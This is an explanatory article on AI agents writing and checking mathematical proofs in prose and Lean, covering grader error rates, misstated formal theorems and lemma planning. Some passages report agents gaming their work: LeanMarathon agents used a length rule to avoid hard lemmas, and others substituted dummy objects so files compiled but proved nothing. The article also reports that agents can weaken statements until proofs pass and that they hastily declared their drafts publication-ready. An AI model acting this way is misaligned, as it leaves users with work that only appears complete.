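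**One claim was argued when it should have been computed.** Another problem concerns non-negative weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability p. The question is for which p the total kept is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. Particular cases are easy to test. With p = 0.4 and three equal weights, at least two must be kept to reach 0.4. This happens with probability 3 · 0.4² · 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 is not one of the values.

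A system from UCLA built its proof on a general comparison lemma for such sums and presented the lemma as a consequence of the literature. The referees showed that the lemma is false by constructing a counterexample. A program that tried a few thousand small cases might have found one before the system wrote the rest of the proof.

An agent can also set out to prove the wrong thing. The first problem was to determine whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but Momus tried to prove that it doesn't. At least four of the 19 rejected proofs, however, included a statement that they were incomplete, and proofs with such a statement will rarely mislead anyone.

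### A $70 draft with wrong definitions

First Proof supplies precise questions. In other projects, the agent must also write the definitions and theorems, so more can go wrong.

Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026), in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a task of this kind. Isabelle is a proof assistant, like Lean. When it prints a formula, it can omit many of the labels giving each object's type, but if it omits too many, it may read the printed formula back as something different. Isabelle already had an algorithm to decide which labels to keep, but its inventors had described what it should achieve only informally, without proofs. The agent had to turn this description into exact definitions and theorems, and prove the theorems in prose.

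It found the right main ideas at the first attempt. It also got a good deal wrong:

- It left out definitions of key concepts, including what it means for a term to be well-typed.
- It proved its two main theorems only for a restricted class of terms, for no good reason.
- Its theorem that the algorithm keeps no unnecessary labels had a loophole that made the statement true for trivial reasons.
- It made a false general claim about the types of lists.

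After three more rounds of human review and revision, the document was ready to formalize. The whole process cost $70 and took two hours of computing and a day of human reviewing, while a human expert needed about five days to write a separate version. Kappelmann and colleagues considered the human version clearly better in its concepts and explanations. Still, the errors in the AI's document had been repairable, since a second agent then formalized it in Isabelle for another $140.

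In the later rounds, the agent had to review its own draft and then simulate a peer review. It found real problems this way, including a misused assumption and some missing lemmas, but a human had to find several of the most serious ones. In both kinds of review, the agent tended to conclude quickly that the paper was ready for publication.

### How often AI graders accept wrong proofs

Many agents, including Numina-Lean-Agent, rely on this kind of AI review before they start on the Lean proof. The review's value depends on both how often the grader accepts wrong proofs and how often it rejects correct ones, because a grader that rejected every proof would never accept a wrong one.

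Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured this trade-off on AI answers to First Proof problems. They used weak models as graders to imitate cases where a problem is too hard for the model checking it. The usual way to strengthen such a grader is to ask it many times and count the votes. When the threshold was set so that the graders rejected no more than 5% of good proofs, voting caught only 36% of the wrong proofs with one model and 43% with another.

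Missed errors matter most when most of the proofs are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 attempts at hard problems are correct, a grader that rejects 5% of the correct proofs and catches 36% of the wrong ones will pass 95 correct proofs and 576 wrong ones. A proof that passes then has only a 14% chance of being correct, up from 10% before the check. This probably explains much of the result of the Erdős audit, where an AI checker had already discarded most of the answers, yet two-thirds of the rest were flawed.

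More votes soon stop helping. If a model misses an error because it can't assess the point at issue, it will usually miss the error again. Nie and colleagues got better results by dividing the work, on the idea that judging a specific objection should be easier than judging a whole proof. One part of their system, OSVerify, splits a proof into progressively smaller pieces and looks for possible errors in each. Another part judges separately whether each suspected error is real and serious. With the same limit on rejecting good proofs, this method caught between 58% and 62% of the wrong ones. In the example above, at least 342 bad proofs would still pass, along with the 95 good ones.

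A current frontier model should do better than these graders on the same proofs, but people will also use it on harder proofs. The method can find errors that a strong model has missed. Nie and colleagues used it to review 11 OpenAI preprints, and in every one it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked.

Competition proofs are easier to grade. Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini check AI solutions to olympiad and Putnam problems eight times, and counted a step as wrong if any run objected to it. This found about 90% of the wrong steps, but each extra run also adds false alarms. Their own method rewrites the proof as a series of small modules with explicit assumptions and conclusions, then checks each module separately. It found about as many errors as an ordinary reading and raised fewer false alarms. On research papers with known errors, both methods found fewer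 of the errors, but the modular method did clearly better. Barkallah and colleagues also cite an older result that Gemini Deep Think was right only half the time when it graded IMO proofs, even though it reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO.

AI judges can pass flawed proofs even when they have an answer key. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive AI judges a correct proof and a marking scheme along with each olympiad solution. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the solutions that all three judges passed. An agent working on a new theorem has no correct proof to compare with, so it will usually judge less accurately.

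Human graders also disagree, though apparently less. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) used 48 solutions to US olympiad problems, with errors planted in the solutions. Two human graders agreed with each other more closely than any AI grader agreed with the human marks. In graduate-level graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the judge seemed to miss subtle errors in definitions, which were also a weak point for Kappelmann's agent.

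A recorded rejection can also be misleading. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which an AI prover declared a problem solved based on two false claims. The log recorded rejections from three AI checkers. Two had found real flaws, but the third had crashed, and the system had stored the crash as a rejection. The overall verdict was still right, but the same fault could cause a correct proof to be rejected, so an agent should record each checker's reasons along with its verdict.

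For someone running an agent, it helps to give the checker one lemma at a time with all its assumptions, ask it for specific errors, and have each objection judged separately. It is probably better to use a different model as the checker, since Kappelmann and colleagues cite evidence that language models are worse at finding their own mistakes than those of other models. If the argument passes, it is worth starting on the Lean proof, which is still needed.

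### A proof with 100 lemmas

Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Each lemma is right with probability 0.99, so all of them are right with probability

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An agent that gets 99 lemmas out of 100 right would therefore produce a completely correct proof of this length only 37% of the time. The result changes quickly with the error rate and the length:

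| Chance that a lemma is wrong | All of 10 right | All of 100 right | All of 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |

The 1% is only an illustration. First Proof grades whole proofs, so we can only roughly estimate the error rate for lemmas. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is 70%, matching its seven successes out of ten, and a typical proof there has ten lemmas that are equally likely to fail, then each lemma is wrong about 3.5% of the time. The rate should be much lower for routine lemmas.

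The calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because many errors can be repaired. A lemma may be false as stated but true in the weaker form that the proof needs, or a different argument may prove it. If nine out of ten errors are easy to repair, a 1% error rate means only a 0.1% chance of a serious error in each lemma, and the chance that a proof with 100 lemmas survives rises from 37% to 90%. Repairs are common in practice. After OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems in October 2026, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 14 proofs that soon needed repairs and three that OpenAI withdrew. In First Proof's second round, most of the proofs that passed came with a request for minor revisions, though these often concerned the citations or the writing.

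The calculation is also too optimistic in one respect, because errors cluster in the hard lemmas. If 99 of the lemmas each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and the remaining one, the crux of the proof, has a 50% chance, the average error rate is still about 1%, but the chance that every lemma is right falls to about 30%. An error in the crux is also the hardest kind to repair. So it is risky to conclude that a proof is probably fine after checking a random sample of the agent's lemmas and finding nearly all of them correct.

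Separate attempts also tend to make the same errors. On the problem about weights and probabilities, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system, which was built on it, both relied on much the same two unsupported lemmas. Someone who saw both proofs might have taken the agreement as confirmation, but the shared model probably led both systems to the same mistake. If three independent checkers each missed 10% of errors, all three would miss only one error in a thousand, but three copies of one model might all miss nearly 10%.

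Clustering of errors within a proof can also make an error-free proof more likely than the independent calculation implies. If a single misunderstanding makes all 100 lemmas wrong at once, and this happens 1% of the time, then 99% of such proofs contain no error and the rest are beyond repair. The independent calculation is best taken as a warning that longer proofs are more likely to contain an error, not as a forecast for any particular proof.

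One response is to use Lean only where it helps most. Schmitt (2025), in *AI-discovered proof on psi-integrals (with Lean formalizat.)*, describes a prose proof by GPT-5 that answered an open question in geometry and that Schmitt and several colleagues had checked. Schmitt used Claude Code and ChatGPT 5.2 to formalize one part, a long series of inequalities with many indices, where it would be easy to make a slip or divide by zero. The geometric part, about a page long, stayed in prose because Lean lacked the necessary definitions. Schmitt estimated that this gave half the benefit of a complete formalization for about 0.01% of the work.

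That division made sense because experts in the field had read the remaining page. Without such readers it would be dangerous, since Lean would check the routine calculations while the step most likely to be wrong stayed in prose.

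## Writing a Lean statement that says what was meant

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, which has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In his post on the Xena blog, Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. With the variables renamed, it is:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
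```

This compiles, but the claim is false. Lean's natural numbers, written `ℕ`, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An agent can disprove it in two lines:

```lean
example : ¬ FermatClaim := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The code should have required x and y to be positive. Lean cannot detect this omission because nothing in the file specifies which theorem Buzzard had in mind. Someone who knows the theorem has to compare it with the code.

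A false misstatement will at least cause trouble later, since nobody can prove it. One that happens to be true is more dangerous. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give the example of someone who wants to state that 3/2 = 1.5 but leaves out the type of the numbers. Lean may then take them to be natural numbers, where division drops the remainder and 3/2 is 1. It accepts both of these lines:

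```lean
example : 3 / 2 = 1 := by norm_num         -- natural numbers
example : (3 : ℚ) / 2 ≠ 1 := by norm_num   -- rational numbers
```

### Common ways to misstate a theorem

Lean gives a value to some expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, list several that catch people out:

| Expression | Ordinary value | Value in Lean |
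|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3, as natural numbers | −1 | 0 |
| 2 / 0 | undefined | 0 |
| √(−1), as a real number | undefined | 0 |

These conventions are convenient in proofs, but a formula containing n − 1 or 1/x may not mean what its author expects when n or x is 0.

Missing hypotheses are another common problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omitted the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, although the textbook stated it. Sometimes the condition is missing from the source too. The mathematician Boris Alexeev encountered this while formalizing a known counterexample to one of Erdős's conjectures, Problem 56. The known counterexample used a parameter of 212, but Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, found a trivial one with parameters as small as 2. Alexeev explains in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that the conjecture needed a hypothesis that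 its wording left more or less implicit. In Problem 480, the Lean code had m ≠ 0 where it should have had n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample to that as well.

Hypotheses can also contradict each other, which makes the theorem easy to prove but useless, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In a combinatorics benchmark, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a statement meant to make N the smallest period of a sequence. It required that no number below N, including 0, be a period. Every sequence has period 0, because shifting it by 0 places changes nothing, so no sequence satisfied the hypotheses.

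A faulty definition does the same damage and is harder to see, because the theorem may look perfect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of mathematical problems in Lean, which once contained a definition like this one for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```lean
def HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

This seems fine until one remembers that Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x. The polynomial 1 + x has the coefficients 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and 0 is even. No polynomial satisfies the definition, which a short proof confirms:

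```lean
example (f : Polynomial ℤ) : ¬ HasOddCoeffs f := by
  intro h
  have odd : Odd (f.coeff (f.natDegree + 1)) := h _
  have zero : f.coeff (f.natDegree + 1) = 0 :=
    Polynomial.coeff_eq_zero_of_natDegree_lt (by omega)
  rw [zero] at odd
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := odd
  omega
```

The correction was to look only at coefficients up to the polynomial's degree.

A correct definition may still be the wrong one for the theorem. Mathlib's `HasSum`, which looks like the natural way to state the sum of a series of real numbers, holds only if the sum is the same in every order. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges, but reordering its terms can change the sum, so `HasSum` does not hold for it with any value. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers accepted a statement with this fault, and a later check in Lean exposed it.

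### Erdős Problem 124

Problem 124 is about writing a number as a sum with one term for each base in a given set, where each term uses only the digits 0 and 1 in its base. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 25 can be written as 13 + 5 + 7, because 13 is 111 in base 3, 5 is 11 in base 4, and 7 is 10 in base 7. The question is whether every sufficiently large number can be written this way for any set of bases d that are all at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

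Erdős listed this as an open problem in two collections in 1997. In late November 2025, Alexeev gave the Lean version to Aristotle, went to bed, and woke up to a complete proof. The proof was correct, but Erdős had probably meant to ask something harder. He had posed a different version in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives both in Lean:

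| | Version that Aristotle proved | 1996 version |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of d that may be used | 1, d, d² and so on | only dᵏ and above, for a fixed k of at least 1 |
| Further condition | none | no number above 1 divides all the bases |

Allowing the small powers makes the problem much easier. List all the powers of all the bases in order of size, with a separate 1 for each base, and let M be any entry. The earlier powers of a base d add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the earlier entries add up to at least M − 1. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is then a sum of entries, each used at most once. In the 1996 version, the smallest powers are missing, so the sums fall short by a fixed amount and this argument no longer works. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution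 to historic math puzzle*, likewise observed that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that Brown's criterion settled what remained.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this as a mistake in formalization, which is a little unfair to the people who wrote the Lean statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, confirmed in a forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), that Aristotle had solved a question Erdős did ask in at least one place. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem, but called this pure speculation. The Lean statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. The main discrepancy was between Erdős's own texts, and comparing the code with the website would not have revealed it. Deciding which version makes sense takes some knowledge of the subject,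 and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to do this for many problems that Erdős stated unclearly.

Before Bloom replied, Buzzard had asked for someone familiar with the problem to check the statement. Buzzard also remarked that the proof was very short, which was unlikely for an interesting open problem. Another participant, James Hanson, objected that no theorem rules out short proofs of interesting results. He is right, but a surprisingly short proof is still a good reason to reread the statement.

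### How often people and AI get statements wrong

Even experts make these mistakes fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth, but audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still found mistakes in 11 of the 50. Seven of the published theorems also turned out to be false as written because an assumption was missing, usually a trivial one. In one paper, an upper bound contained the logarithm of a quantity that could be 1. In that case the logarithm is 0, so the theorem required a positive number to be no bigger than 0.

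In the much larger Formal Conjectures collection, Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 statements and 511 corrections by October 2026. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 corrections by cause. Nearly half fixed statements that misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and another 35% fixed mistakes about how Lean treats some type or operation. Only 16 fixed errors that came from the source.

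Lean statements about programs have similar problems. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification, which is a Lean statement of what a correct program must do. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the benchmark with Claude Code and two other coding agents and judged 80 of the specifications to be flawed. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

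Slips in writing Lean accounted for 48 of the 80. The most common, in 15 tasks, was writing "and" instead of "implies". Suppose a specification should require that if a list is non-empty, the program returns its largest element. With "and", it also requires the list to be non-empty, so no program can meet it on an empty list. In 12 tasks, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than the author intended. In 13 further tasks, the reference was sound but the English description allowed another reasonable reading.

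Trying to prove the programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Claude Code wrote programs and proved that they met 34 of the flawed specifications, most often where the flaw had made the specification weaker.

Automatic checks can help find such flaws. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checker on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 statements, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the checker certified a fault, such as a counterexample or an assumed axiom. The versions overlap, so these numbers are not error rates.

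AI systems that write statements from scratch are improving, but their output still needs checking. In *Sage*, Zhang (2026) tested a system that revises its statements using Lean's error messages and comments on the statements' meaning. Given four tries at each competition problem, it produced a faithful statement that compiled for 73.3% of the problems, compared with 42.0% for an earlier model. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a small test on research papers, in which the first author compared seven compiled formalizations with the original theorems. Three were unfaithful: one had a `sorry` inside its central definition, another covered only one direction of an equivalence, and the third made the main objects trivial.

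### Why misstatements can be common among proved theorems

Suppose a collection has 100 Lean statements, of which 10 are misstated. Eight of the 10 are easy to prove, for example because a hypothesis is contradictory. An agent tries all 100:

| | Statements | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90 | 30 |
| Misstated and easy | 8 | 8 |
| Misstated and not provable | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 38 |

The agent proves 38 theorems, and the kernel accepts all of the proofs, which are correct. But eight of the theorems (21%) differ from what was intended, twice the share of misstatements in the original collection.

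The share of proved theorems that don't say what was meant depends on how hard the faithful statements are to prove. If the agent can prove 80 of the faithful statements, 8 of its 88 theorems are unfaithful, or 9%. If it can prove only two, the share is 8 of 10, or 80%. Something like this happened in the Erdős audit of Gemini's prose answers described earlier, where 50 of the 63 technically correct answers missed the intended question. So when an agent proves a famous open problem, the statement deserves a much closer look than when it proves a textbook exercise.

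The share of proved theorems that are misstated also depends on whether the misstatements are easier or harder to prove than what was meant. A post-release audit of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures found 14 unfaithful, of which three were weaker than intended, four were unprovable, and seven were at least as hard as the original. If only two of the 10 misstatements in the example were easy and the other eight were unprovable, 2 of 32 proved theorems would be misstated, or 6%, which is less than the starting share.

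Ammanamanchi and colleagues saw both effects in benchmark scores. They tested two AI provers on 20 statements with certified faults, and neither could prove any of them. After the team corrected the statements, one prover proved three and the other proved two. On a different benchmark, the provers' scores fell when people repaired statements that had been too weak.

### When Mathlib lacks the definitions

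The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines because Mathlib already defines whole numbers and powers. Much of modern mathematics needs definitions that Mathlib lacks. Browning and colleagues looked at 207 recent papers and judged that Mathlib had all the definitions needed to state the main theorem of only 40. For another 30, writing the missing definitions would be a major research project. Problems about integers are safer, and *OEIS Open* (2026) gives this as a reason for testing AI on conjectures about integer sequences.

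One of Buzzard's two extreme cases is a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The statement relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Anyone who wants to be sure that it states the conjecture correctly has to understand a large part of that code, even before there is a proof to check.

The other case is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

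Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for some errors. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition accidentally let in too many groups, the theorem would become easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

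### Checking a statement before proving it

It is best to settle the statement before starting the proof, because an agent allowed to edit both can weaken the theorem until its proof works. A statement written in advance also gives later proofs a fixed target. Formal Conjectures already contained the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem when mathematicians announced a counterexample to the first and a solution to the second in 2026. Lean proofs then confirmed both results against the existing statements.

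OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also uses the collection's statement, with only technical changes. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's prose proof. If this is right, Lean has not verified the prose argument, but the theorem in the Lean file still holds.

**Checking a statement means reading every definition it uses.** Lean Compass, part of Yanahama and Sannai's Lean Atlas, finds the definitions that need reading. It follows the dependencies of a theorem's statement and ignores anything that only the proof uses, since the kernel checks the proof. For a theorem about Brownian motion, this reduced the list from 227 items to 14. Across three projects that consist mostly of proofs, the average reduction was 94% to 99%. It was 59.8% for six theorems from a project on Fermat's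 Last Theorem and 27.3% for a cryptography project with many definitions. These figures count items rather than reading time, and one item may be a long definition. The tool also treats Mathlib as correct, which is reasonable, but readers still need to check that a Mathlib definition such as `HasSum` is the one they want.

**Proving simple consequences and test cases can expose mistakes in a statement.** Each new definition should have an example that satisfies it and one that does not. Trying to prove that 1 + x satisfies `HasOddCoeffs` would have revealed the mistake. For a theorem, it helps to find one case that satisfies all the hypotheses, which shows that they do not contradict each other, and then to try 0, 1 and the empty set. Over a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are supporting statements of this kind, including 2,144 tests. In their prompt for AI audits, Browning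 and colleagues also suggest checking special cases and looking for an easy proof or disproof.

Test cases also catch errors in the source. One benchmark problem states that every integer solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfies x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ for some n, where u = y − 2x. The solution x = 0, y = 1 gives √3 on the left, which is not a power of 2 + √3. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, the source had swapped x and u. The Lean version repeated the error and also omitted the definition of u. Lean can silently treat a misspelled name as a new variable, so they advise turning this feature off with `set_option autoImplicit false`.

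**The user can check a Lean statement by having it translated back into prose.** The translator should be a person or a fresh AI session that sees the Lean code and its definitions but not the original theorem, because someone who already knows what the code should say can easily read a missing condition into it. The user then compares the translation with the original theorem, hypothesis by hypothesis.

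AI judges are useful for checking statements, but their verdicts should not be final. In *Beyond Compilation*, human reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 statements that AI judges had passed, but one of the 44 was the faulty `HasSum` statement. The judges' objections are less reliable than their approvals. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 found 91% of a set of known faults, but only about a quarter of its objections were correct. *M2F* (2026) uses a human audit as its only test of faithfulness, because an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the statement.

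Lean code for a research paper may also leave out the main theorem, as some of OpenAI's did. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that compares a paper with its Lean code and reports how much of each result the code covers. It was right for about 92% of 98 items, so it is good for finding gaps but cannot replace reading the main theorem.

If the original wording has more than one reasonable meaning, the best person to ask is its author. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a tool for Claude Code and Codex that stops to ask the author. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. But their result is about all possible texts, and an author can often resolve a particular ambiguity with a short reply.

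**Statements with planted errors are good practice for reading Lean.** Liehr and colleagues used a game to teach their group to read Lean. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of the same theorem, one taken directly from Mathlib and the other with a subtle error, then tried to work out which version was wrong and where the error was. Anyone can play this game with a coding agent, and it's good to start with a theorem whose correct Lean statement is only a few lines long.

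## Planning in prose and testing each lemma before proving it

Once the agent has a faithful Lean statement, it needs an idea for the proof. Prose helps most at this step, when the agent chooses an approach and splits the proof into lemmas small enough to prove in Lean. But a lemma introduced this way may be false, and the agent may spend a long time trying to prove it before noticing.

### From a prose draft to a Lean sketch

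*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for writing proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. First, a person or a language model drafts a proof in prose. A language model then turns the draft into a formal sketch, which states the intermediate claims without proving them, and an automated prover tries to prove each claim. Later systems such as LEAP still broadly follow these steps.

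One of their examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft completes the square. In Lean, the sketch could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  -- a square is never negative
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - 5/28) ^ 2 := by
    sorry
  -- multiply out the square
  have h2 : 28 * (a - 5/28) ^ 2 = 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25/28 := by
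    sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` introduces an intermediate claim. The tactic `linarith`, which does linear arithmetic, derives the theorem from the two claims, since 25/28 is less than 1. The file compiles, so the plan works if both claims are true. `exact sq_nonneg _` proves the first claim, and `ring` proves the second.

The automated prover solved 20.9% of 244 competition problems alone and 39.3% with sketches made from human proofs. When Jiang and colleagues had the model write sketches directly, without a prose proof, the prover solved 34.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from splitting up the proofs, and a smaller part from the prose. Drafts by a language model did almost as well as human proofs, at 38.9%, although the model wrote 100 drafts for each problem. Wrong drafts did little harm because Isabelle checked the resulting proofs.

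### Lemma plans and parallel work

A lemma plan, or blueprint, lists all the intermediate claims in a research proof and records which lemmas each proof will use. The dependencies must not be circular.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the whole plan in one Lean file. Each lemma has a Lean statement, the same statement in prose, a prose proof and a list of the lemmas it depends on. An automatic check rejects any change that makes the prose proof cite different lemmas from those the Lean proof uses. It also rejects lemmas that nothing else uses, because they often mean that an agent has stopped working towards the theorem.

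A Lean proof can use a lemma before anyone has proved it, so several agents can work on different lemmas at once. Their proofs will fit together as long as nobody changes the statements. LeanMarathon assigns a lemma only when everything it depends on has a proof, which is stricter than necessary. The agent assigned the lemma may write its proof and add helper lemmas just before it, but cannot edit the statement. If the agent finds a fault in the statement, it files a report, and a separate agent repairs the plan. Any proof that no longer compiles after the repair is reset to `sorry`.

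In three runs on two research papers, the system merged 135 pieces of work from these agents, as many as 16 in one round, without conflict. It proved all seven target theorems, using GPT-5.5 throughout. The runs cost about $1,070 for 258 lemmas and theorems, or roughly $4 each. Given the same papers, Aristotle left gaps in both, after more than 40 hours on one and 24 on the other.

A paper's prose is a poor guide to how many lemmas a plan will need. One theorem's proof took about 62 lines in the paper and roughly 84 lemmas in Lean. A step the paper called "a routine calculation" took about 14 of those lemmas, and a step introduced with "an induction gives" took 22. The proof grew most where the paper relied on standard probability and analysis, and less in the number theory, because the paper explains that part in detail.

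Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, recommend keeping each lemma to at most 300 lines of Lean. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.5 to formalize statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model trained on some data will do on new data. They found that the quality of the output fell when lemmas were longer than this. Newer models can probably handle longer lemmas, but a short one still takes less work to redo if it fails, and a person can check its statement quickly.

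Agents should not be allowed to give up on a lemma just because its proof is long. An earlier version of LeanMarathon let an agent declare a lemma impossible to formalize if its proof would exceed a set number of lines, and agents used this rule to avoid hard lemmas. After about twelve days, that version had proved none of its targets and still had 26 `sorry`s. In the new version, an agent may report a lemma only for a concrete defect, such as a counterexample. If the proof is long, the agent has to add helper lemmas and continue. The new version finished the same paper in about three days. However, the redesign also let the repairing agent read the original paper for the first time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

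### Whether a prose plan helps the Lean proof

Most of the evidence indicates that a prose plan helps. As described earlier, Numina did much better with its prose prover than without it. In the statistical learning project, the agent failed about 70% of the time when given loose instructions. Its failure rate on first attempts fell to about 15% when humans supplied a task file with the target statement, the names of useful lemmas, a detailed proof plan and rules for the agent. These are rough estimates by the people running the project, and the file contained more than a plan, but the difference is large. The agent proved only about 15% of the library's statements entirely alone and needed a full prose proof for another 40%.

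*MathAdv* tested a much smaller kind of help. Each hint gave the model the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, such as which theorem would be most useful for a problem. The hints improved the Lean results of two general models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, but made those of two specialised provers, both versions of Goedel-Prover, substantially worse.

One likely reason is that the specialised models had become bad at using ordinary language. When *MathAdv* asked for answers without Lean, the DeepSeek models got 58% and 67% right, and both Goedel provers got 4.9%. The test covered only two models of each kind, and a theorem's name contains much less than a full plan. Still, it is probably best to give a specialised prover the Lean statement of a lemma without the explanation, and to give a general coding agent both.

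Easy problems need little planning. In the same benchmark, Codex solved 21 problems that its underlying model failed to solve without tools, but only seven of its proofs contained a chain of three or more intermediate results. Most successful agent proofs were short, and many worked because the agent found the right theorem in Mathlib.

### Hidden gaps and missing mathematics

A plan can look complete and still leave out the hardest part. For one theorem in the statistical learning project, the first plan justified a step with "Fatou-type arguments". Fatou's lemma compares the integral of a limit with the limit of the integrals, and in Mathlib it requires functions that are never negative. The function here was t log t, which is negative for t between 0 and 1, so the lemma did not apply directly.

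The agent failed at first. The second version of the plan listed useful lemmas but did not deal with the negative values, and the agent kept returning `sorry`. The third moved an unrelated difficulty into its own lemma. The fourth supplied the missing idea: t log t never falls below −1/e, so adding 1/e makes it non-negative and Fatou's lemma applies. It also specified which of Lean's number types to use. With this plan, the agent succeeded on its first attempt. Zhang, Lee and Liu report that retrying with an unchanged plan almost never worked.

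Published proofs have gaps too. One of the papers in the LeanMarathon runs used the bound aₙ ≥ eⁿ for a range of indices, although its argument allowed the bound to fail at the second-to-last one. An agent noticed this while trying to prove the step, and the repair needed a weaker version of an earlier lemma. Still, the AI's plan is the first place to look for a defect. In the largest run, 26 of the 32 defects were places where the plan had departed from a sound argument, and the other six were gaps in the paper.

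Sometimes the plan is correct but depends on mathematics that Mathlib lacks. *MathAdv* gives the example of a theorem about curved spaces whose standard proof uses the Bishop–Gromov inequality. A mathematician can cite this inequality in a few words, but Mathlib lacked both it and several definitions needed to state the theorem. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) therefore has a model judge each step of a prose plan before anyone writes the sketch. It judges how hard the step will be in Lean, rather than mathematically, and whether a search has found a relevant theorem. A plan with one disproportionately difficult step goes back for revision.

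How well this works depends heavily on how much of the needed mathematics is missing from Mathlib. In one LeanMarathon run, the plan needed a fact about the Dirichlet eta function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function, that Mathlib did not have. Over five rounds, the system added deeper lemmas until it reached ones it could prove, then used those to prove the earlier ones. It was less successful with OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which rests on a large body of number theory that Mathlib lacks. The agents replaced the missing objects with dummy ones. The file compiled but proved nothing of interest, and the run stalled when later steps needed the real objects.

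### Three false lemmas that survived AI review

An agent can fill a gap in a plan but cannot prove a false lemma. Lean will not reject the lemma, because a false statement followed by `sorry` compiles just as a true one does.

The statistical learning project had three false lemmas, and each had survived several rounds of review by the AI itself:

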